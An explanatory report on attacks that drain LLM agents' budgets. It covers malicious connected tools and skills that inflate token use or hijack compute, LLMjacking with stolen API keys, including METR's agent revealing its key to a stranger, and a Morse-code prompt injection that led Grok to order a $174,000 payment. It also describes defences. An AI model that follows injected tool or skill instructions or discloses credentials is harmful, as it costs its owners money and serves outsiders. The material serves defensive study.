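A tool installed on the owner's machine can also take computing power through its own code, without involving the model. Hu and colleagues had coding models write 100 malicious tools for each of 13 harmful behaviours, including seizing the main processor and seizing the graphics processor. A program ran each tool and accepted it only if it behaved as intended. With commercial models, each accepted tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents to produce. The researchers also hid the malicious code in 5,727 real tools.

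LeechHijack has to get the model to do the work, but these tools run their own code when the agent calls them. Hu and colleagues treat the result as sabotage that slows down the agent, and they don't measure any gain to the attacker. An attacker could presumably use the processors profitably, such as by mining cryptocurrency, but the owner could then detect this from the signs MITRE lists.

Scanning the code in advance worked poorly. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, missed every tool in its sample that seized a processor. Cisco's MCP scanner flagged fewer than 1% of harmless code repositories, but it missed all the standalone tools that seized a processor. Combining six scanners reduced the share missed to 8% of tools that seized the main processor and 85% of those that seized the graphics processor. Few people would use this combination to decide what to install,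 because it also flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories.

### What the stolen work is worth

A thief who steals model time through a tool saves only what the answers would have cost to buy. If a subscription costs *S* per month, an equivalent answer costs *v* to buy, and a share *r* of hijacks return a usable answer, the thief needs *S* / (*r* × *v*) hijacks a month to get answers worth the price of the subscription.

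At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an answer to a short question costs just under one cent, assuming 200 tokens of input and 200 of output. At LeechHijack's 77% success rate, a thief would need about 2,700 hijacks a month to get answers worth the price of a $20 subscription. If each hijack used 6,000 tokens, the victims would together lose roughly $25 to $147, depending on how well their caches work.

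Longer answers are worth more to the thief. If every attempt worked, 500 stories like the one in Unit 42's demonstration would be worth $20. But many simple jobs don't need a top model, and if a model at a tenth of the price would do, the thief needs ten times as many hijacks to get the same value. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending the same question to several victims and comparing the answers to improve accuracy, which would require even more hijacks.

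A tool that hijacked one call in ten would need about 900 calls a day to produce 2,700 hijacks a month. For the thief to save $2,000 a month, the tool would need 90,000 calls a day. The thief would also have to maintain a tool good enough to attract that much use, and would get answers only when somebody called it. An honest business might well earn more from a tool that popular.

If the tool can reach a key, stealing it is simpler than hijacking the agent. Hu and colleagues note that a tool on the owner's machine inherits the agent's access to files, including any .env file that holds keys. A stolen key with $20 of credit is worth as much as those 2,700 hijacks, and the thief can choose which model to use and when.

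Hijacking makes more sense than stealing a key when the tool runs on a remote server, or when the model provider runs the agent and there is no key on the machine to copy. It may also last longer, because the hijacked agent's log accounts for all the charges. Key theft is somewhat easier for a scanner to catch. Cisco's scanner missed only 7% of the standalone tools that sent a local file to the attacker, and 20% when the code was hidden in a real tool. The scanner still missed at least 90% when the code hidden in a real tool seized a processor.

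None of these studies documents a real theft of model time through a connected tool. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own agents in isolated test environments, Unit 42's demonstration was a proof of concept, and Hu and colleagues created the malicious tools they tested. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because victims would have trouble noticing. The low returns probably discourage most thieves, but they would not discourage an attacker who only wants to run up the owner's bill and doesn't need useful answers.

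## How can outside text multiply an agent's bill?

Denial of wallet was a concern before AI agents existed. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) studied it in serverless computing, where a developer uploads a small program (a function) and a cloud company runs it whenever a request arrives. The developer pays for each run based on how long it takes and how much memory it uses. If an attacker floods an ordinary server with requests, the server slows down or crashes. A serverless platform starts more copies of the function instead, so the service stays up and the developer gets a larger bill. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) notes that conventional monitoring often misses these attacks because they don't disrupt the service.

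Nobody had publicly recorded a denial-of-wallet attack when Kelly and colleagues wrote, so they built a small serverless platform and attacked it themselves. One machine triggered more than 130,000 runs in an hour, but limiting requests per address was enough to contain it. They worried more about "leeches", programs that send requests slowly enough to stay under such limits. They estimated that 1,000 machines sending 2,000 requests an hour each would cost the developer about $40,000 a month, for roughly 1.4 billion requests at less than three thousandths of a cent each.

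An attacker can also make each request more expensive. Kelly and colleagues tested a function that shrinks uploaded images, and it ran about 41 times as long on the largest image as on the smallest. Agents are especially exposed to this method because a single request to an agent can cost dollars.

### Why the owner pays for the same text repeatedly

The owner pays again for each earlier tool result whenever the agent's software resends the conversation. Suppose the initial prompt has *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* tokens, and the agent calls the model *N* times. The first call sends *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the last *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. The total is

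*N* × *P* + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) × *T* = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for an attack through a connected tool. The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which also go into the history.

An outsider who controls the tool controls *T* directly, and can influence *N* by giving the agent reasons to continue. With *P* = 2,000 and *N* = 10, raising *T* from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens has this effect at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

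| | Results of 1,000 tokens | Results of 20,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total input | 65,000 tokens | 920,000 tokens |
| Cost at the full input price | $0.52 | $7.36 |
| Cost if the cache works throughout | $0.12 | $1.97 |

If the agent then makes 20 calls instead of 10, the longer results bring the total to 3.84 million tokens, or $30.72 at the full price, which is about four times the cost of 10 calls.

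The last row of the table includes the charge for filling the cache. Anthropic's rate card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, sets the price of storing text for five minutes at 1.25 times the ordinary input price. At the same multiple, storing text on Fable 5.2 would cost $10 per million tokens. The owner pays this once for each new piece of text, then only the cache-read price each time the model reads it again.

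Caching therefore cuts both bills by about three quarters, but the attack still multiplies the bill by about 16, slightly more than the 14 without a cache. With a cache, rereading is so cheap that most of the cost comes from storing each result once, and that cost grows in proportion to the number of calls. At these prices, rereading becomes the larger part of the bill only after about 100 calls.

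These savings depend on the provider. In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, caching reduced the cost by 50.2% at Mistral and by only 0.9% at Groq.

### Six attacks and a ratio of 14,293

Zhang, Xia and colleagues assume that the owner has already connected a malicious or compromised tool. The tool gives a plausible answer with padding and a reason to call it again, such as more search results on the next page. Unlike LeechHijack, the attack doesn't need the agent to do any useful work for the attacker. They tested six versions:

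- The direct version returns a similar amount of padding each time.
- The polymorphic version changes the format and length of the padding, so that a filter looking for repetition misses it.
- The cross-tool version sends the agent from one tool to another, which hides the loop from anyone watching a single tool.
- The stealth version starts with short results and lengthens them later.
- The output version gets the model to write long replies, which cost more per token than input.
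- The adaptive version watches whether the agent keeps calling and tries to stay just below the point at which a limit would stop it.

The test system DoW-Bench ran 243 sessions on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. But among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the most expensive cost $3.40 and the median was about $0.72. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents.

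The ratio is much more dramatic than the cost because it compares the whole session with its first call, rather than with a normal session. In the example above, the ordinary run already has a ratio of 32.5 (65,000 divided by 2,000), and the attacked run has one of 460. With an initial prompt of only 50 tokens, the attacked run's ratio would be about 18,000, even though its total input would be slightly lower.

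DoW-Bench's sessions started from a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens, which helps explain the very high ratios. Ordinary sessions also had high ratios, up to 208.7 on GPT-4o. An agent with lengthy standing instructions would have a much lower ratio for the same waste.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues separately compared attacked and ordinary sessions that each made four tool calls. The attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the ordinary ones, so the large bills seem to depend heavily on how long the agent keeps going. On Llama 3.3, all nine direct attacks ended within two rounds, with an average ratio of 22.6, while the stealth version averaged 385.7.

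### Shortening the history

Removing old tool results is the obvious way to keep the owner from paying for them repeatedly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three policies: keeping all earlier results, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries of the facts. Ordinary code generated the summaries, so they didn't require another model call.

Keeping everything cost 22% to 36% more than deleting it and 21% to 30% more than summarising it. But after deletion, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results with each of two providers, compared with 10 and 11 when they had the summaries.

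Summaries are clearly the better choice here, but the saving is modest. They also don't limit how many more calls the agent makes, and the important facts may be harder to extract with ordinary code from a messy web page than from a test record.

### Four checks before the next call

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also put four checks in the agent's software, which run before a tool result goes back to the model. These are the middle of their three settings:

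| Check | What it limits | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Tokens per call and per session | 20,000 and 50,000 |
| Growth | The increase from one prompt to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the increase is also above 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | Rounds in a row, calls per round, total calls | 5, 3 and 15 |
| Spending | The cost of the session so far | $0.10 |

In the worked example, the growth check would stop the agent before it sent the first 20,000-token result back to the model. The owner would have paid for one call, whose input cost about 1.6 cents.

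The checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of the three settings. The growth check stopped most of them, and it wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions. An attacker who knows the growth check's limit can stay below it, so the researchers also tested the checks on seven sequences they built, most of them designed to avoid that check. The other checks stopped those, and the most expensive sequence reached $0.105. In live tests, the checks caught 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's request-size limit blocked the other two.

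Long but legitimate work was a bigger problem. The five-round limit stopped all 60 workflows in a test where each needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied the limit only if the history was also growing suspiciously, it stopped none of them. The $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven.

One response is to let the agent earn a larger budget. The budget starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 after the agent completes 7 of 10 milestones, then to $0.16 after all ten. The surrounding software verifies the milestones, so neither the model nor a tool can raise the budget by claiming progress. With this policy, an agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed $0.10 cap. The fixed cap cut off nine tasks before they were finished.

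The test doesn't show how much of this improvement came from verifying progress. An agent could earn a budget of up to $0.16, and the researchers did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, under which agents might have completed just as many tasks. The earned budget would have an advantage over a higher fixed cap during an attack, because an agent making no progress would have to stop at $0.10, but this test included no attacks.

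With the fixed cap, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when it was tested first, and 9 of 12 when it was tested second and the cache was already full. An owner choosing a cap would need to know whether the cache will work, because the same $0.10 buys much less without it.

Another weakness of the spending check is that it refuses calls only after the session crosses the limit, so the owner still pays for the call that crossed it. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by calculating the most a call could use and reserving that amount before sending the call. They divide the task into subtasks in advance and give each one a single token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying. Interrupted subtasks share a separate, limited reserve.

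These controls worked best against very long tool results. The longest results pushed an agent without the controls to an average of 912,800 tokens per task, about five times its normal use, while the agent with them stayed between about 201,000 and 219,000 for all result lengths. The controls helped less when the attacker used repeated false errors, reducing token use by about 5% in the heaviest attack.

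The protection sometimes kept the agent from finishing the user's task. When the attacker inserted long text into up to four results, the controlled agent used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for the other agent. The method also requires an operator who can define the subtasks beforehand and check in a database whether each one is complete. This is realistic for processing refunds but much harder for open-ended research.

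Such safeguards seem to be rare in public MCP code. Zhang, Xia and colleagues searched 3,830 repositories of MCP servers and connection software for signs of the four kinds of limit. They found at least one in 71 repositories (1.9%), and none had all four. However, they argue that the limits belong in the agent's own software, which they didn't search. The scan shows that an owner can't count on the tool to limit costs, but it gives little evidence of how many agents have their own limits.

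### What the other large ratios measure

Four other studies report multiples from 2 to 658, but they don't measure the same thing.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built MCP servers that hold back the real answer for several calls and make the model write a long filler sequence each time. Over *n* calls, the model can write up to *n* times the maximum length of a single reply. The server then returns the real answer, and the agent usually completes the user's task.

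In *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also has to get the agent to choose the malicious tool. A model first writes attractive names and descriptions for the tool. In another stage, the attack analyzes what the agent did with the tool's results and rewrites those results to make the agent waste more tokens.

The remaining two studies use skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share them in public collections. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits an attack called Work Loop across five skills. One gets the agent to record that it has finished a piece of work and should start another, and a later skill instructs it to follow that record. *SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) rewrites ordinary skills to include needless analysis and repeated quality checks.

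| Study | Ratio | What the researchers divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 65.5 to 658 | Average output tokens under attack, by average output tokens normally |
| Li and colleagues | 32.4 on one model, 2.7 on average on four others | Token cost under attack, by normal token cost, with each output token counted as five input tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | 2.2 to 36.4 | Total tokens under attack, by normal total tokens, for each task and then averaged |
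| Zheng and Chen | 5.4 to 10.1 on average, 75.9 at most | Total tokens with the most wasteful rewritten skill, by the average of three normal runs |

The 658 comes from Mistral Large, which normally wrote only 87 tokens per request and wrote 57,255 under attack. At Fable 5.2's output price, that is an increase from about a third of a cent to $2.29. Another model, Seed-32B, wrote 90,298 tokens under attack, which would cost $3.61, but its ratio was only 95 because it normally wrote 950. The attack with the highest ratio was therefore not the one that would have cost the most. (These figures exclude input, which would add to both bills.)

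The 32.4 multiplier in *A2M* comes from GLM-4.6, the model on which Li and colleagues refined the attack. The same attack only doubled the cost on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 called the malicious tool in 76.3% of tasks, nearly as often as GLM-4.6. An attacker who knows which model the victim uses, and can afford to refine the attack on it, could probably do better than the 2.7 average suggests.

Dong and colleagues tested Work Loop on 15 tasks with each of six models. The average ratio was lowest on Gemini 3.5 Flash and highest on Kimi K2.6. The average counts small and large tasks equally, so an average ratio of 36.4 doesn't mean that the total bill for the 15 tasks grew 36.4 times.

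In the simplest form of their mathematical model, each round of a loop costs *c* and the agent starts another round with probability *q*, so the expected total cost is *c*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.9, the agent does ten rounds on average. A small increase in *q* to 0.95 raises the average to twenty and doubles the expected bill.

The attack was much more effective when split between skills. On GPT-5.4, Work Loop used 15 times the normal number of tokens with five skills, but only about 1.1 times when the researchers merged them into one. A defence that told the agent to check such records against the user's original request halved the ratio to 7.5. But it also made the agent worse at ordinary work. With no attack present, the share of checks its work passed fell from 86.7% to 56.3%.

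Zheng and Chen give the clearest dollar figure for a real programming agent. On one very simple task, a rewritten skill raised the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.5 from $0.21 to $5.41. The averages in *SkillBloat* are closer to a skilled attacker's best result than to a typical one, because the researchers tried about 20 rewritten skills per task and reported the most wasteful. The stronger model wasted less in both pairs they compared, with GPT-5.5 averaging 6.0 and GPT-5.4 Mini 10.1.

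The user may notice nothing wrong with the work itself. With the most wasteful skills, Codex with GPT-5.5 still completed 88% of tasks, compared with 94% normally. Work Loop didn't worsen Kimi K2.6's results, but it made Claude Sonnet 5's much worse.

Monitors that look for harmful content don't help much either. Zhou and colleagues asked the model to watch its own behaviour and had two safety models read the complete log, but each method flagged fewer than 3% of their attacks. This is unsurprising, because a long filler sequence contains no harmful content. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the maximum cost, but the attack usually continued until it reached the limit.

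### Who would do this for no direct gain?

Kelly and colleagues compare denial of wallet to sabotage. In their main example, a company wants to hold back a start-up that threatens its business, so it sends the start-up slowly increasing amounts of fake traffic. The start-up pays for the computing and, believing it is becoming popular, may borrow money or expand. When the fake traffic stops, the start-up is left with the debts and few real customers. The attacker would ideally stop within one to six months, before anyone examines the accounts closely.

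They also suggest that a powerful political group could use the method against a smaller opponent, leaving it less money for organising protests. Some attackers may want revenge or a ransom, as in ordinary denial-of-service attacks, and others may only want to cause trouble.

An attack through a connected tool is less suited to sabotaging a particular company, because the attacker has to get that company to install the tool. A tool in a public directory would mostly harm other users. At DoW-Bench's median of $0.72 per session, causing $10,000 of damage would take about 14,000 sessions. A rival would probably find it easier to send expensive requests to an agent that already answers the public, such as a customer-service chatbot.

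A low spending cap makes financial damage harder to cause, but it can help an attacker who wants the agent to stop working. Kelly and colleagues describe the same problem in serverless computing, where limits on use can turn denial of wallet back into denial of service. With a $0.10 cap on each task, an attacker can prevent the agent from finishing by making it waste ten cents.

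## How do stolen AI keys become free computing for others, and what has stopped it?

Unlike an attacker who only runs up an agent's bill, a thief who copies the agent's API key can use the account for their own computing and sell access to others. METR, which evaluates AI models, lost a key this way in March 2026.

### How METR lost its key

According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal computer rented from Amazon's cloud service. The researcher had deliberately made the machine reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and its login could fail open, letting everyone in when the check broke. For several days, anybody who found the site could talk to the agents.

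METR suspects the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also installed an SSH key, which lets someone log in to a machine remotely. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR did not pay for them.

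Agents in ResourceHijackBench rarely handed over a resource when asked for it. But a single leak is enough to expose a key, even if the agent refuses every other request. METR doesn't say which model its own agent used or how often the attacker had to ask.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce spurious error messages, so staff had grown accustomed to strange readings.
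- Its usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit a rate limit.
- METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it had no natural spending ceiling, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on a key like this one.

A small company would probably have noticed an extra $29,000 a day much sooner. METR eventually realised that the increase was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It replaced every credential on the machine and revoked the researcher's access.

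METR has since introduced security reviews for public apps and added spending alerts to keys where possible. It has also worked to eliminate false alarms, which may matter as much as adding the alerts, because staff who see many false alarms learn to ignore alerts.

In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to top models. The hackers used agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. METR found no sign that the hackers had obtained any non-public data.

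### How thieves find and test access

Thieves can usually get keys without extracting them from an agent. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that some take valid credentials from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that developers routinely write keys directly into apps and scripts. A closed-source app can also expose a key, because the file users download contains it. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format, so a simple pattern search can find them.

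Other thieves break into a server and look for keys there. In a case the security company Sysdig described in May 2024, attackers took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites.

A thief may not need a key. Many people run models on their own machines with programs such as Ollama, and some leave them open to the internet. In a 2026 report, Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. When a thief uses one of these servers, the owner loses processor time and pays for the electricity but isn't billed for tokens.

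Scanners find such servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers set up in late October, which received their first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the servers, such as which models were available, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Counts of "attacks" on decoys are therefore a better measure of how many people are looking for servers than of how much they steal.

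After finding a key, the thief has to learn what it gives access to. The script in Sysdig's 2024 case could check credentials for ten AI services. On Amazon's service, the attackers sent a deliberately invalid request, and the type of error they got back showed whether the key could be used to run the model. No model ran during the test, so it would not have shown up as extra token use. Sysdig suggests treating this kind of error as an alarm.

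The attackers also checked whether the account was recording prompts and answers. By September 2024, some had started switching that recording off, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). Amazon's separate audit log still recorded which model they called, but not what they asked it.

### How sellers turn access into money

Customers usually reach the stolen accounts through the seller's reverse proxy. They never see the key, so they can't copy it and stop paying the seller. A seller with a pool of keys can replace one that stops working, perhaps without customers noticing, so revoking a key protects its owner but may hardly affect the seller's business.

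Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, followed one of these businesses for the security company Pillar:

1. Bots searched the internet for open model servers and MCP servers.
2. Computers linked to the seller tested what the bots had found, typically two to eight hours later. They tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and assessed the quality of the answers.
3. A marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency.

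Pillar, which sells protection against this kind of attack, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. By late January, most of the traffic came from a different operation that was looking for MCP servers, probably as a way into companies' internal systems. Cohen and Fogel traced the marketplace to someone using the alias "Hecker", but they don't report how many customers it had or how much real victims lost.

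Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) gives better evidence of losses, drawn from incidents that Google's security business Mandiant investigated. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access (Muncaster, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, 2026). Google calls the sellers' proxy services "LLM Mixers". One offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single company with almost $1 million in model costs.

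The seller would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so its revenue was probably much smaller than the victim's loss. Customers on an unlimited plan have no reason to limit their token use, and neither does a seller who isn't paying for the tokens. The trade can therefore cause large losses even if it isn't very profitable.

Some cheap access doesn't come from stolen keys. SOCRadar describes sellers who collect free trials, resell quotas meant for students and start-ups, or split one subscription among several users. Protecting keys better would raise sellers' costs but would not end the market.

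### What people do with a stolen model

In 2024, many users of stolen keys just wanted a free chatbot. Sysdig read the prompts of thieves who hadn't checked whether the account was recording them, and about 95% involved role-play. One user, apparently a student at a Russian university, wanted help with a project about chatbots. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia, and Sysdig argues that this created demand for stolen access.

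By 2026, attackers were also using stolen models to run other attacks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Symantec discovered when the agent's operators sent their full instructions to a decoy server, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions called for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent had about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning for targets, stealing databases and controlling infected machines.

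Using a stolen model saves the operators money, hides who they are, and protects them from bans, since the provider sees the victim's account. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the model's instructions were to treat reading API keys and .env files as ordinary development work. If the agent worked as intended, it could use a model stolen from one victim to find the keys for stealing from the next.

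Symantec's decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the case shows only what the operators planned. But on June 12, 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool, so more than one group had the idea.

### From estimated losses to real ones

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 and estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The figure was a worst case based on Amazon's default quota for Claude 2, then a leading model. The quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

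500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

In September 2024, Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a newer and more expensive model. Neither figure came from an actual bill. The traffic Sysdig observed came in short bursts, with 61,000 of about 85,000 requests arriving within three hours on one day in July.

Two years later, Google reported real charges of this size. Muncaster quotes Google as seeing more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, about three times the hourly rate of Sysdig's July burst. The Google figures that Muncaster quotes don't support the claim in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* that costs can reach six figures in six minutes.

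Some of the Google victims had never turned on an AI model service. Cloud companies often require customers to request access to a model first, but Sysdig had warned in 2024 that this only slows thieves down, because a thief with sufficient permissions can make the request. Owners who don't use AI still need an alert for when someone enables it.

### How quickly thieves find a published key

Leaked cloud keys were a problem long before language models. For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) monitored new files on GitHub for nearly six months. They found newly published secrets in a median of 20 seconds, and about 81% of the secrets were still public roughly two weeks later. The 20-second figure doesn't show how quickly thieves used the keys.

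In 2023, Unit 42 tracked a campaign it named EleKtra-Leak. The attackers used Amazon keys within five minutes after they appeared on GitHub, mainly to mine cryptocurrency.

A programmer who notices the mistake after an hour is therefore probably too late. Deleting the file isn't enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions and somebody may already have copied the key. The owner has to revoke the key and then check what any thief did with it.

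Red Sky Alliance describes a case, investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which a thief used a leaked Amazon key with full administrator rights to create a new user and subscribe to AI models. Revoking the original key would not have removed the new user, which is easy to miss.

### What the controls changed

GitHub's secret scanning searches public code for leaked keys in known formats and notifies the company that issued each key, which can revoke it or warn its owner. GitHub can also block an upload that contains a recognisable key. Blocking should work better than scanning afterwards, since thieves may need only minutes to exploit a leaked key. However, programmers can override the block, and some secrets have no recognisable format.

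When Amazon learns that a customer's key is on GitHub, it automatically attaches a quarantine policy that forbids certain actions, such as starting new machines. The key still works for other purposes, so the owner's services don't suddenly break.

Unit 42 believed that the EleKtra-Leak attackers were finding keys that Amazon's automatic detection had missed. This is consistent with the quarantine working on the keys Amazon does catch, but it doesn't show how much theft the quarantine prevented. A quarantine also has to be updated as thieves find new uses for stolen keys. One that blocked launching new machines but allowed calls to models would stop mining but not LLMjacking.

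Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody finds the leak. The owner can lose at most the thief's rate of spending multiplied by the time left before the credential expires. With one hour left, the loss would have been about $1,200 at the average rate in the METR case, and would be about $4,200 at $100,000 a day. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the thief can't renew the credential or use it to create a permanent one. The key in Fortinet's case was long-lived and could create new users.

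Default quotas can also limit the loss. Sysdig's worst case of $46,080 was the quota multiplied by the price, so halving the quota would have halved the loss. However, one attacker in Google's report got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. The attacker also tracked the cost of the theft on the victim's billing page. A quota for the whole organisation would probably be harder to get around than one for each service account, provided the stolen credential can't be used to raise it.

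For exposed servers, Cohen and Fogel recommend requiring a login, limiting the rate of requests and keeping MCP servers off the public internet. A login should stop thieves who only look for open servers. But the METR researcher had also set up a login, so owners should also check from outside that it keeps people out.

Few good measurements exist of how much any of these controls reduced theft. The controls probably shorten the useful life of many stolen keys, but they haven't stopped the trade. Google expects criminals to increasingly favour LLMjacking over mining cryptocurrency on stolen accounts.

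### Google keys that became secrets

Developers can expose keys without making a mistake, although most advice about leaked keys is written as if they had made one. Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed secrets, described such a case in February 2026. For years, Google had told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in a public web page, where any visitor could read them. The keys mainly identified which project was using the service.

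Google later used the same kind of key for Gemini, its language model. When somebody enabled Gemini in a project, any unrestricted key already in that project also worked for Gemini. If a developer had published a map key years earlier, a colleague who enabled Gemini could give that key access to a paid language model without either of them knowing.

Truffle Security found 2,863 working keys with this problem in a public archive of web pages, though this count doesn't show how many were stolen. Stolen Gemini access led to a bill of about $82,000 in one case.

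Secret scanning on GitHub would have been a poor defence, because the keys were on ordinary websites and their owners had good reason to ignore a warning. Restricting each key to the service it was made for works much better. A key restricted to Maps cannot be used for Gemini, even if someone enables Gemini in the same project. According to Sugue's summary, Google's November report advises restricting keys by model and usage.

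### When the agent itself holds the key

An agent can use its owner's account without being able to read the key. The owner can keep the key in a broker, a separate program whose data the agent can't access. The agent sends its request to the broker without a key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. The agent therefore can't reveal the key to a stranger who asks for it.

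The broker doesn't prevent resource hijacking, because it will still pay for work that a stranger asks the agent to do. Attackers may try both hijacking and credential theft. When the security company Sekoia ran a decoy version of Flowise, a platform for building agents, one attacker stole its credentials and also tried to misuse its agent.

The METR case shows how differently the controls work when the agent is the source of the leak:

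| Control | Likely effect on METR's loss |
| --- | --- |
| Scanning public code for keys | None, because the attacker got the key from the agent |
| A login that keeps everyone out when it breaks | The attacker could not have reached the agent |
| A broker that holds the key | The attacker could have used models through the machine, but could not have taken the key elsewhere |
| Credentials that expire after an hour | Each stolen copy would have cost about $1,200 at most, at the attacker's average rate, but the attacker could have come back for more |

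How well the last two controls work depends on what else the attacker can do. METR's attacker could log in to the machine over SSH, so they could have collected each new credential as it arrived or sent requests directly to a broker. Either control would still have tied the theft to that machine, so shutting it down would have ended the theft within an hour. The attacker could have kept using the copied key after the machine was gone, until METR revoked the key.

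A broker on a separate machine can also keep its own record of every request. METR's staff had trouble telling the theft from their own evaluations because both used the same general account. Separate credentials for each agent would have made a sudden jump in one researcher's use easier to see, even at an organisation used to large bills.

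## How have attackers made agents pay them directly?

An attacker who can make an agent send money doesn't need to find buyers for stolen computing power. On May 4, 2026, a payment bot called Bankrbot sent a stranger about $174,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

### The transfer from Grok's wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to Bankrbot in ordinary language, including in public posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes four steps:

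1. The wallet held a Bankr Club membership in the form of an NFT, a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain. The membership reportedly gave the wallet wider permission to make transfers.
2. The attacker sent Grok a public message, reportedly in Morse code.
3. Grok replied in public with a plain-English version, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the money.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order and sent the attacker 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB.

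The transfer is certain because the blockchain is public. John gives the transaction's identifier and block number in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. But the attacker deleted the message, and John reports that nobody recovered its text, so the Morse code can't be checked against the original.

The accounts also differ on how the NFT got into Grok's wallet. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records that the attacker reportedly sent it, and John agrees, but CryptoSlate says it was already there when the attacker found it. If the attacker did send it, a stranger could widen the wallet's permissions without the owner's consent, which would be a serious flaw even without the prompt injection.

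OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the DRB at $150,000 to $200,000. The $174,000 figure, reported in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and elsewhere, is the approximate market value at the time. The attacker sold the DRB almost immediately and may have received less, since selling that much at once tends to push the price down.

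Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds came back. The other 20% would be worth about $35,000 at the same valuation. Some reports described what the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw. According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force rejected this and called it theft. The group said the attacker offered to return the money only after the DRB community had obtained his personal details.

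### Which check was missing?

Bankr said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. But Grok uses that account to answer strangers, so anyone who could get Grok to post a payment instruction could spend the money. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, split between two programs. Grok's account had authority over the wallet and Bankrbot could carry out payments, but neither checked whether the owner wanted the payment.

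An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack. The block disappeared when Bankr rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block, along with optional controls that restrict API keys or stop Bankrbot from acting on X replies.

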